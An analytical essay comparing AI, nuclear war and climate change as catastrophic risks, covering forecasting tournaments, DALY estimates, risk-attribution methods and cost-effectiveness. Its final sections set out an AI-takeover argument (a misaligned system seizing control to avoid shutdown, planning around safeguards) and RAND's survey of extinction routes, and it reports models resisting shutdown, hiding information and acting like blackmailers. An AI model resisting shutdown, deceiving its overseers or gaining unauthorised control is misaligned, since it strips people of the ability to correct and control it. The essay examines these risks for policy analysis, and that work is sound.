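The category includes more than the deliberate misuse of AI that its name suggests, and more than the AI-designed biological weapons that most coverage of the report concentrated on. *Human extinction 'now possible' doctors warn* (Cribb, 2026) quotes the commission's account of several routes to disaster. People might use AI to design a plague, bring down governments or wreck financial systems, and false AI output might spread through medicine and food production. The last route is "loss of control through the emergence of agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", in which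 AI systems pursue goals of their own and gain access to money, infrastructure or physical tools.

The 10.4 billion DALYs therefore cover AI both as an amplifier and as a hazard. The tournament's forecasters estimated the odds that AI would cause extinction without separating these routes, so their estimates cannot be used to work out how much of the total belongs to each.

### Why is the climate figure so low?

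The figure for AI is about 5.5 times the figure for climate change. The climate figure covers only direct harms that researchers can measure today, such as deaths from heat and polluted air. Europa Press notes that it excludes drought, displacement and effects on mental health. It also excludes any war or collapse of government that warming might help to cause.

To make up the difference, the missing harms would have to add 8.5 billion DALYs. At 70 DALYs per death, that is about 120 million deaths over 75 years, or 1.6 million a year. By Cribb's account, the commission expects conventional wars to kill 81 million people by 2100. Climate change would therefore have to indirectly kill about one and a half times as many people as those wars. A few severe famines could cause much of the climate toll.

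Other choices make the climate figure look too high. The commission compares a good outcome with warming of 4.4 °C, although current policies point to about 2.8 °C. If harm rose in proportion to temperature, 2.8 °C would cause only about 0.7 billion more DALYs than 1.8 °C, and probably fewer, since each further degree tends to do more damage than the last. The commission also doesn't seem to have reduced the climate figure to reflect how unlikely 4.4 °C is, as it did for the worst AI and nuclear outcomes.

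The commission's 2100 cutoff leaves out more of the harm from climate change than from the other threats, because carbon dioxide emitted this century will keep the planet warm for centuries. A nuclear war in 2090 would cause most of its deaths within a few years. Climate change's low ranking is well supported for direct harm before 2100, but much less so for the total harm from today's emissions.

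### Why the totals cannot be added

Adding AI's 10.4 billion to nuclear war's 9.35 billion would not give the total burden of dangerous technology. Dockrill (2026) explains in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the researchers calculated each burden separately, so a sum would count some losses twice. For example, air pollution and childhood malnutrition have their own entries on the list but are also among the harms of climate change. The same double counting would arise if an AI system helped to start a nuclear war.

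The entry for education shows that the unit, oddly, counts harm only to people who are born. Better schooling lowers the total partly by making people healthier and partly because educated women have fewer children, which leaves fewer people to fall ill. The unit likewise excludes the generations who would never be born after an extinction. This hardly matters for most of the 17 threats, but it makes a great difference for AI and nuclear war.

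### The 2022 forecasting tournament

Humanity has never gone extinct or suffered a nuclear famine, so the odds can't be calculated from past cases. The commission instead relied on experts and *superforecasters*, people chosen for their unusually accurate past predictions. Anderson traces the commission's figures to the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a US nonprofit, ran from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, about 30 of whom specialised in AI.

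Participants first made their own forecasts, then argued in teams and revised them. The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to see who was right, so for the long-range questions they paid people for predicting what the other participants would say. They also gave prizes for persuasive written arguments. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years, and extinction meant that fewer than 5,000 people survived. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

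| Event | Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Nuclear catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Nuclear extinction | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |

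The superforecasters' ranking depends on both the severity of the outcome and the date. They thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. For 2030, they ranked nuclear war first for both outcomes because nuclear weapons already existed, while they expected sufficiently dangerous AI to come later, if at all.

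A rough calculation can combine the two thresholds by assuming that extinction kills 9 billion people and any lesser catastrophe kills 10%, the minimum. Using the superforecasters' odds for 2100, the expected deaths are about 50 million from AI and 42 million from nuclear war. This is nearly a tie, as in the Lancet report, but most of the AI deaths come from extinction, while most of the nuclear deaths come from wars with survivors. The commission's figure for nuclear war, 133 million, is higher, which makes sense because a war that killed more than 10% of people could easily kill a third.

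Using the AI experts' odds, the same calculation gives about 350 million expected deaths from AI. The 11% gap between AI and nuclear war in the Lancet figures is tiny compared with the disagreement over the odds, so the commission's results give no good reason to rank either threat above the other.

### Was climate change in the tournament?

Participants forecast global temperatures and the progress of clean technology, but the organisers did not ask them how likely climate change was to cause a catastrophe or extinction. The organisers' definition of a catastrophe, which set a threshold of 10% of humanity dying within five years, would have excluded most climate disasters anyway. Warming that killed a billion people over 50 years would not meet it, and neither would harm from AI that built up slowly.

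The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 9.05%. Their figures for AI, nuclear war, pathogens and natural disasters add up to just under 8%, which leaves about one percentage point for everything else, including climate change. This is only a rough guide to where climate change might have ranked, because medians from separate questions need not add up to the overall median and the pathogen figures come from a follow-up survey.

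A separate exercise the same year did cover climate change and extinction. Good Judgment (2022), a forecasting company, put 22 climate questions to its superforecasters. Almost all of them thought catastrophic effects were possible but extinction was not, and they expected crop yields to keep rising. Their combined forecast was a 1% chance that climate change would be a necessary cause, though perhaps not a sufficient one, of human extinction by 2100.

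It would be a mistake to compare that 1% with the tournament's results and rank climate change above both AI and nuclear war. The tournament's superforecasters put the total chance of extinction from all causes at 1%, so if both figures were right, climate change would have to be a necessary cause of every possible extinction, including one by AI. More likely, the two exercises produced numbers that aren't comparable. "Necessary cause" is a broad test, which would include a nuclear war that happened only because of a drought.

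### Why did experts and superforecasters disagree about AI?

The two groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's mind in four months of discussion, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

Many of the arguments were about whether AI could kill everyone. Sceptics pointed out that millions of people live in remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the large effort needed to hunt them down. They also expected people to defend themselves, perhaps with AI of their own. Participants who were more worried replied that there were many possible methods, such as engineered pathogens or attacks on supply chains, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. It might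 also make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, in which case living somewhere remote would not protect people.

The superforecasters and experts also disagreed about how soon very capable AI would arrive, but this explains only part of the gap. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour. The superforecasters who answered raised their estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Even with this assumption, the superforecasters' estimate was lower than the experts' original one.

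There are reasons to doubt both groups. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about extinction from AI is common. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the ones most interested in the subject. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions about the next two years or less, mostly in politics and economics.

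The payment scheme rewarded people for predicting others' answers, but that skill may be a poor guide to whose risk estimates to trust. People who were better at it gave lower estimates. In the top fifth, the median chance of extinction from AI was 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, though only five experts were in that group. Hadshar cautions that superforecasters did better mainly because they were good at predicting other superforecasters. They form a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so their success may reflect familiarity with each other's views more than insight into AI.

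### How well did they foresee AI progress?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The clearest failure was on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that on four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

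By contrast, forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.6 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity also cost much more than either group had predicted.

The AI result weakens the case for the superforecasters' low odds, because by their own answers faster progress should make them more worried. It does not show that the experts' 3% is right, since someone can misjudge how quickly AI will learn mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in both did no better than a simple extrapolation of existing trends. The reviewers also found almost no link between accuracy on these questions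 and beliefs about risk in 2100.

More recent estimates of AI risk are generally higher. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, and their median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Anderson also collects personal estimates. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. A year earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly". Elon Musk has put the odds of "annihilation" at 20%.

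These people know the technology well, and unlike the tournament's participants they have seen what recent models can do. But a few well-known individuals are not a representative sample of experts, and "really badly" could include many outcomes less severe than extinction. They also didn't give matching estimates for nuclear war and climate change, so their numbers can't be used to update the whole comparison. A rerun of the tournament could provide that update if it asked the same people about all three risks.

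### Ord's estimates and RAND's assessment

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance of an existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, and a 1 in 1,000 chance each from nuclear war and climate change. He therefore put the risk from AI at 100 times that from either of the others, whereas the tournament's superforecasters put it at five times that from nuclear war. Ord presented the numbers as his own rough judgement. They are now mainly of historical interest, though people still quote them often.

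Part of the difference arises because Ord was estimating existential risk. A nuclear war that killed 8 billion people would not count as an existential catastrophe if the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation, but a permanent AI takeover that killed nobody would. Measured in the Lancet Commission's unit, the war would cause an immense loss, and the takeover would cause little or none if people stayed healthy.

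Readers who share Ord's concern for future generations would consider a 1% chance of extinction far worse than a 10% chance of losing a tenth of humanity, though both mean 90 million expected deaths in a population of 9 billion. People who care only about those alive this century may consider the two about equally bad. Better data would not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

The *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis and colleagues, 2024), which the US research organisation RAND prepared for the US government under a 2022 law, discusses the likelihood, consequences and uncertainty of six threats: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid and severe climate change, and AI. It does not try to reduce them to one number. RAND concluded that human-made threats had been raising the overall risk and would probably raise it further in the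 coming decade. It treated AI partly as an amplifier of the other risks.

This approach is less useful to an official who has to divide a budget, but it makes clear that an opinion about AI is a different kind of evidence from a count of craters.

### Are the AI probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways to estimate a probability. Insurers count similar past cases, but there are none for extinction by AI. Astronomers calculate the risk of an impact using a well-tested theory of how asteroids move, but no comparable theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the resulting figures are guesses that look more precise than they are.

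A forecaster's good record is little help, in their view, because skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to very rare events. Such forecasts are also hard to check. In the tournament, the chance that humanity avoids extinction by AI until 2100 was 99.6% according to the superforecasters and 97% according to the experts. A century without such an extinction would be almost equally likely on both views, so it would barely favour either. There is only one human species, so we cannot test the forecasts by counting whether about four or about 30 of a thousand similar, independent risks come true.

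The wording of a question can also change the answer. The institute asked some members of the public for the chance of extinction as a percentage and others for odds such as "1 in 1,000". Those asked for odds gave answers about a million times lower, according to a reader's summary under Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One of the institute's staff replied that the effect was probably much smaller for experts, who had already thought about the subject, and for superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousandth as large would be enough to change the rankings.

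Defenders of the numbers reply that nobody can avoid judging probability. A government that refuses to estimate the risk and spends nothing on it is behaving as if the risk were negligible, and an explicit figure at least gives others something to criticise. The blogger Scott Alexander argued earlier in 2024, in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, that some people do give reliable probabilities for one-off events, in the sense that what they call 70% likely happens about 70% of the time. That record is good evidence for their forecasts of elections and wars, but weaker evidence for a risk of 0.4%, where even a skilled forecaster gets very little feedback.

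Decisions may also need less precision than the critics suppose. In the tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did. Yet when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both groups gave AI the largest share. The superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked to imagine a world that spent nothing on these risks and had $50 billion to divide. They seem to have thought that nuclear war deserved more money in total but that AI had been more neglected.

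How precise an estimate of risk needs to be depends largely on the cost of the policy. The estimates of AI risk that Hadshar lists range from James Fodor's 0.0005% to Ord's 10%, a factor of 20,000. Suppose a measure would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction from AI. If it cost $10 billion, each expected death prevented would cost about $2,900 on the superforecasters' odds and $2.2 million on Fodor's. US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, so the measure would meet their standard on either estimate. If it cost $10 trillion, as a long halt to AI development conceivably might, those figures would be about $2.9 million and $2.2 billion.

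The unreliability of the numbers is therefore a weak objection to cheap measures, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible. Their argument is much stronger against using a particular percentage to justify very costly restrictions. The calculation also assumes that the measure removes a tenth of the risk, and for AI that reduction is about as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

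## When one threat sets off another, which should be counted?

When two threats help cause the same catastrophe, the same deaths can be counted under both. The Lancet Commission's researchers warned against adding their totals for this reason. Because of this overlap, better probabilities alone would not be enough to rank AI, nuclear war and climate change.

Suppose two nuclear powers are in a crisis and both use AI in their warning systems. The crisis has a 0.6% chance of leading to nuclear war. If they kept AI out of those systems, the chance would be 0.2%. Without a crisis, using AI in them would not lead to war.

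Removing AI would cut the risk from 0.6% to 0.2%, a reduction of 0.4 percentage points. Removing the crisis would cut it to zero, a reduction of 0.6 points. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 1.0 point, more than the whole risk, because both include the 0.4 points that exist only when AI and the crisis occur together.

### Three ways to count

The simplest rule is to count by final hazard. All 0.6 points go under nuclear war, and AI gets nothing. A government can then see how likely it is to face a nuclear war, which it needs to know when planning shelters or hospitals. No war is counted twice, but the list doesn't show that AI tripled the risk. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar rule in online advertising, where companies often give all the credit for a sale to the last advert the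 customer clicked, even if an earlier one made the customer interested.

A second rule is to count how far the risk would fall if one cause disappeared and everything else stayed the same, which gives 0.6 points to the crisis and 0.4 to AI. Such overlapping totals are common in medicine. In the data that Luo and colleagues use, 4.51% of workers who smoked and were exposed to asbestos got lung cancer, compared with 0.95% of those who only smoked, 0.67% of those who were only exposed to asbestos and 0.12% of those with neither exposure. Among workers with both exposures, removing smoking would therefore have prevented about 85% of the cancers, and removing asbestos about 79%. Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* describes a debate over whether such figures may add up to more than 100%. A sum above 100% is fine as long as nobody reads the figures as shares of a whole.

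People who want to divide the total risk among its causes can use the *Shapley value*, a method game theorists devised to split a group's joint earnings among its members. It adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and each cause's share is the average amount the risk rises when that cause is added.

| Order | Risk added by the crisis | Risk added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis first, then AI | 0.2 points | 0.4 points |
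| AI first, then crisis | 0.6 points | 0 points |
| Average | 0.4 points | 0.2 points |

The shares now add up to 0.6. The Shapley value divides a risk completely and gives equal shares to causes that contribute equally. *A New Measure of Attributable Risk for Public Health Applications* used game theory to propose a method for risks with interacting causes, and justified it as the only one that satisfies three reasonable principles.

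Someone still has to choose those principles. The main formula that Luo and colleagues use gives the same split as the Shapley value when there are two causes. It assigns 52% of the responsibility for a doubly exposed worker's cancer to smoking, 46% to asbestos and the rest to background causes. But they also try treating an employer's negligence as more blameworthy than smoking, which raises asbestos's share to between 56% and 57% and makes it the main cause, although the medical data are the same. A ranking of global threats could change in the same way, so anyone who publishes one should state the counting rule.

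### What happens when someone splits a cause in two?

Shapley shares also depend on how finely an analyst divides the causes. Suppose the crisis in the example happened only because a drought struck during an old border dispute. If the analyst lists the drought and the dispute separately, each receives a share of about 0.23 points and AI receives 0.13. AI's share has fallen by a third, though neither the AI nor the risk of war has changed. Climate change may now appear on the list because of the drought.

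Removing AI still lowers the risk by 0.4 points, however the analyst describes the crisis. But removing either the drought or the dispute would lower it by 0.6, so the three reductions now add up to 1.6 points when the total risk is only 0.6. This kind of double counting gets worse as researchers trace the causes of a catastrophe more carefully.

One cause can also act through another. Luo and colleagues assume that neither of their two causes affects the other, but AI might help to start the crisis, for instance through a forged video. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (2008) warns against ignoring the order in which causes act. If the crisis had only a 50% chance of happening without AI, removing AI would cut the risk from 0.6% to 0.1%, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.4.

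### Which rule should guide decisions?

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that Shapley values measure impact better than counting what would change if one contributor were removed. He has a point when several donors fund one project and each claims all of the benefit, but the Shapley value can give the wrong answer when deciding what to do next. Suppose a government would pay $1 billion for each 0.1 point of risk removed, and keeping AI out of the warning systems costs $3 billion. This would remove 0.4 points, which is worth $4 billion to the government, so it should go ahead. If the government used AI's Shapley share of 0.2 points instead, it would value the measure at $2 billion and reject it.

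A government should base its decision on how much removing a threat would lower the risk, but that figure changes once it has taken another measure. If diplomats settle the crisis first, keeping AI out doesn't lower the risk any further. If the government keeps AI out first, settling the crisis lowers the risk by only another 0.2 points. The government therefore has to compare packages of measures.

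Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, recommend something close to this. They founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a US think tank, and they point out that a large risk is not always a good opportunity, because the available measures may be expensive or do little. Their formula for the cost-effectiveness of a measure is

(P₀ − P₁) × X / C

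where P₀ is the chance of a global catastrophe without the measure, P₁ is the chance with it, X is the severity of the catastrophe and C is the cost. The chance covers every kind of global catastrophe, so nobody has to decide whether a war that AI helped to start belongs to AI. The formula's main weakness is that it uses one severity for all catastrophes.

The size of each threat still matters when a measure would reduce one threat but increase another. If a measure reduces both, it hardly matters which is larger. Baum and Barrett's example is the launch of a superintelligent AI system, which might take control but might also help prevent other catastrophes. Whether to launch it depends partly on how dangerous the world would be without it.

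### What do specific measures achieve?

The most detailed estimates are for nuclear war. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median answer was 5% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters. Participants then judged six policies and clearly favoured two: a secure communications network between the leaders of nuclear-armed states, and fail-safe reviews of those states' nuclear systems. In the invented example, the network would address the crisis and the reviews would address the warning systems.

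| Policy | Who answered | Cut in risk if adopted | Chance of adoption | Chance of adoption with $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis network | Experts | 25% | 15% | 25% |
| Crisis network | Superforecasters | 15% | 10% | 18% |
| Fail-safe reviews | Experts | 20% | 15% | 30% |
| Fail-safe reviews | Superforecasters | 10% | 7% | 10% |

On the experts' medians, spending $500 million would make fail-safe reviews 15 percentage points more likely, and the reviews would cut a 5% risk by a fifth, so the expected fall in risk is 0.15 percentage points. If the war killed 10 million people, the spending would prevent 15,000 expected deaths, at a cost of roughly $33,000 each. The network would cost about $40,000 per death prevented. On the superforecasters' medians, the cost per death prevented is about $1.7 million for the reviews and $420,000 for the network, so the two groups disagree about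 which is more cost-effective.

All four figures are well below the $10 million or more that US regulators typically accept, and a war could kill far more than 10 million people. But the figures come from multiplying medians of opinions that nobody can check. The experts thought all six policies together would cut the risk by half, and the superforecasters thought by 42%.

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, assumed that preventing a climate catastrophe would cost 4% of the world's consumption every year. They calculated that people should be willing to pay 4.8%, or 18% if they were much more averse to large losses. Their numbers, which they call rough, leave out other benefits of cutting emissions, such as cleaner air. There is no comparable evidence of how much risk a given sum spent on AI safety research removes, only models based on opinion.

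### Food reserves and capable states

The three counting rules divide up the chance of war, so they leave out measures such as a food reserve, which saves lives without making war less likely. Suppose the war in the example is the smallest in Xia and colleagues' study, with 27 million direct deaths and 255 million from famine. At a risk of 0.6%, the expected toll is about 1.7 million. Keeping AI out of the warning systems would prevent 1.1 million of these deaths, and a plan that fed half of those who would otherwise starve would prevent about 0.8 million. These figures add up to more than the expected toll because they count some of the same deaths twice. Doing both would prevent about 1.4 million deaths.

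Keeping AI out looks better in this comparison, but the food plan would also help after a volcanic eruption or several failed harvests. If famines of the same size from other causes had a combined chance of about 0.3% over the same period, the food plan would prevent as many deaths as keeping AI out. This is the main argument for general measures, and it gets stronger as more threats are added to the list.

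Grain stores suit a short emergency better than a nuclear winter. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) write that storing five to ten years of food for everyone would be very expensive and slow, and that buying it quickly would leave millions more people malnourished. They prefer preparing "resilient foods" that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. In one version of their model, planning and research cost between $26 million and $190 million.

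They also compared spending on resilient foods with spending on AI safety research, by the effect on humanity's long-term future. In the published version, a model based partly on a survey of risk researchers gives 98% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on resilient foods, and 84% confidence for the hundred-millionth dollar.

These percentages are much less certain than they look. One input, the reduction in humanity's long-term potential from a full-scale nuclear war, ranges from 1% to 90% in the model. Denkenberger and colleagues concede that doubts about the model itself greatly reduce their confidence. They work on resilient foods, though two of the four have also published on AI safety. Their view of AI predates ChatGPT. The comparison is a good reason to fund some research on resilient foods, but not to take money from AI safety.

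The best use of the next dollar may differ from the best use of the whole budget. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues were 50% to 88% confident that spending about $40 million on preparing for a loss of industry would do more good than spending it on AI safety. They still concluded that AI safety was more important overall and should get more money in total.

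Capable states would help against even more threats than food reserves would. GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* argues that governments should plan for global catastrophes together, because many of them require similar warnings, emergency plans and repairs. The *One Earth* scientists likewise want governments to address the drivers that threats share. *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies* argues similarly for stronger health systems.

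Building resilience is sensible, but there is little evidence on what it would cost or achieve. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) cites a review in which measures against disasters typically returned about four times their cost. That is encouraging for projects such as flood defences, but it doesn't show that preparing for a nuclear winter would return as much. A government also can't buy competent institutions the way it buys grain. And Baum and Barrett note that resilience is no help if a catastrophe kills everyone at once, as an AI takeover might.

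### The case against spreading effort thinly

If one threat is far larger than the rest, general measures can be a distraction. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* gives an example in which the largest extinction risk is 1 in 100,000 a year and the next is 1 in 10 billion. Cutting the largest risk by a tenth would do more good than halving all the others.

Whether AI dominates in this way depends on whose estimates one uses. Ord's estimates imply that cutting AI risk by a tenth would remove ten times as much existential risk as halving the risks from both nuclear war and climate change. The extinction odds that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament imply that the same cut would reduce the risk of extinction about as much as halving the risk from nuclear war. AI is not the largest risk in their forecasts of catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity.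 The case for concentrating on AI is therefore strong for people who accept odds like Ord's and care mainly about extinction, and much weaker for everyone else.

Paying for one very expensive measure can also make another no longer worth its cost. In one of Martin and Pindyck's examples, two catastrophes are certain to happen, and each would halve future consumption. People would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent either one, but only 60% to prevent both, because the first sacrifice leaves them poorer and the second hurts more. If prevention costs 35% for each catastrophe, they should prevent only one, even though either would be worth preventing by itself. This matters for a long halt to AI development or very rapid emission cuts, but hardly affects a $500 million crisis network.

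In Martin and Pindyck's model, whether a government should spread its money across threats also depends on how the cost of reducing each one changes. If each further cut in a threat costs about as much as the last, the government should deal with nearly every threat fully or not at all. If the first cuts are cheap and the last ones are extremely expensive, it should partly reduce each one. The second case seems closer to the truth for AI, nuclear war and climate change, since fixing a methane leak is much easier than eliminating all emissions, and reviewing a warning system is much easier than abolishing nuclear weapons. That favours taking the cheap steps against all three before paying for the most expensive steps against any one. The exceptions are measures that work only when nearly complete, such as a crisis network, which is of little use if one rival refuses to join.

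## Does the systemic view misjudge AI?

Systemic-risk researchers look for danger in the links between threats and in the weak points of the societies exposed to them. Some critics say this method underrates the risk from AI, because a very capable system could take control of a healthy society without any cascade. Others say it overrates that risk, draws attention away from better-documented harms, or makes claims that nobody could prove wrong.

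### A takeover needs no cascade

The case that the systemic view underrates AI has four premises:

1. Developers could soon build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. Such a system might pursue aims that its developers did not intend and could not correct.
3. It would then have a reason to take control, because people might otherwise switch it off or change its aims.
4. Defences designed for accidents would not stop an opponent that can plan around them.

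If all four are true, even a rich, peaceful and well-governed country could lose control to an AI system, and research on grain stores and power grids would not address the main danger.

Many people who work on AI expect it to automate most AI research within a few years, Williams writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). They expect the faster research to quickly produce systems better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Williams thinks it would be wrong to dismiss this view, since well-informed people with good forecasting records take it seriously. Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* (November 2026) that if trends continue, AI capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year, but might not.

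There is also some evidence of unintended aims. Anthropic has told potential investors that AI models have resisted shutdown, hidden information and acted in ways resembling blackmail, as Keverenge reports in *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (2026). This behaviour is firmer evidence than the accompanying warning about "existential risks", which is of little use for judging probability because companies have legal reasons to mention even remote dangers in a prospectus.

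But resisting shutdown takes far less capability than taking over a country. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and gaining access to real-world systems. Developers have since released more capable models, and Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own.

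Some insiders rank AI above every other threat. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, as writing that "no other human activity poses this level of danger". His former colleague Evan Hubinger agreed, and added that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system pursue the aims people intend. Critics suspect AI companies of exaggerating the danger to raise their valuations, a motive that seems less likely for someone who has just resigned. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs AMI Labs, disagrees with the ranking. He considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear one, though he told people to treat any estimate as a wild guess.

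The premise about planning most directly challenges the systemic method. Suppose a power station has three independent safeguards, and each is out of order on one day in ten. An accident on a random day has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting past all three. But an opponent that could see their condition and wait up to a year would have about a 31% chance of finding a day when all three were down, assuming a safeguard's condition on one day doesn't affect its condition the next. An engineer could not learn of this risk from even a complete record of past accidents.

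Defenders of the systemic view can reply that a hostile AI system would still have to act through existing institutions and infrastructure. It would need electricity and computers, and it would probably need money and human helpers, at least at first. It could get these more easily in a country with insecure banks, poorly protected power grids and officials who don't share information. Some defences also work against accidents and opponents alike. For example, a power station that staff can run by hand is harder to disable through its software.

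Social conditions also affect whether anyone builds such a system and releases it too early. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists competitive pressure, corporate indifference and coordination failures among the factors that worsen every kind of AI risk, including the risk from systems with aims of their own. Researchers who take the systemic view are well placed to study these factors.

This reply shows that systemic research is relevant to a takeover, but not that resilience would prevent one. How much resilience would help depends mostly on how far the AI's abilities exceed ours. Each obstacle would slow an AI that is only somewhat better than people at planning and give someone a chance to notice, but a vastly better one may find a way past obstacles that we think are secure. Disagreements about the systemic view of AI are often about the size of this gap.

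### Could AI use other threats to kill everyone?

A second objection is that AI could make other threats worse, but not bad enough to cause extinction. An AI system would need some physical means of killing people, and the known means would either leave survivors or be extremely hard to use. This objection assumes that a very capable system would not discover a much more effective means.

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, examined nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. They asked only whether AI could cause extinction by these means, not whether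 it would try, and did not count a collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The researchers considered three ways AI might cause a nuclear launch. A government could give AI a role in the decision, AI could deceive the people who decide, or it could gain unauthorised control. They found no plausible way for any of these to cause human extinction. Even if AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions would not reach everyone, because people are too numerous and widely spread. The fires would produce less ash than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland.

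A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. But he and his colleagues concluded that someone could probably design a combination of diseases that killed nearly everyone it reached. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, which AI would have to find and infect or kill in some other way. The team couldn't say whether this was likely, but did not rule it out.

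The RAND team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. But factories can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the weight of plastic the world produces each year, could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat", and one that might refute the hypothesis. However, it was unclear what AI would contribute.

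In all three cases, the researchers thought extinction was implausible unless someone deliberately sought it. They concluded that an AI system could cause extinction only if it had that goal, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded or deceived people while hiding its plan, and kept running after its human maintainers had died.

Three of these four conditions are abilities, and a system capable enough to have one would be more likely to have the others. If each condition had an independent 20% chance, the chance of all four would be only 0.16%. Because the abilities are linked, the real chance could be much higher, although the system would still need the goal.

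The study's results support the systemic view more than its headline conclusion does. The researchers noted that an attacker might combine methods, for example by using nuclear weapons against the survivors of a plague. A disease that killed 99% of people, followed by a war and famine that killed 99% of the survivors, would leave about as many alive as a single disease that killed 99.99%. The researchers also warned that the survivors of a collapse would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer also recommends systemic measures, namely fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful warming gases and better surveillance for pandemics. He opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits, but he supports research on AI safety.

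The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that RAND had no reason to assume a very capable system would use only these three means. This criticism is fair, because the study can show that particular plans would be hard but can't cover plans that nobody has thought of. But the critics can't describe those plans either, and one commenter asked them for a single concrete example.

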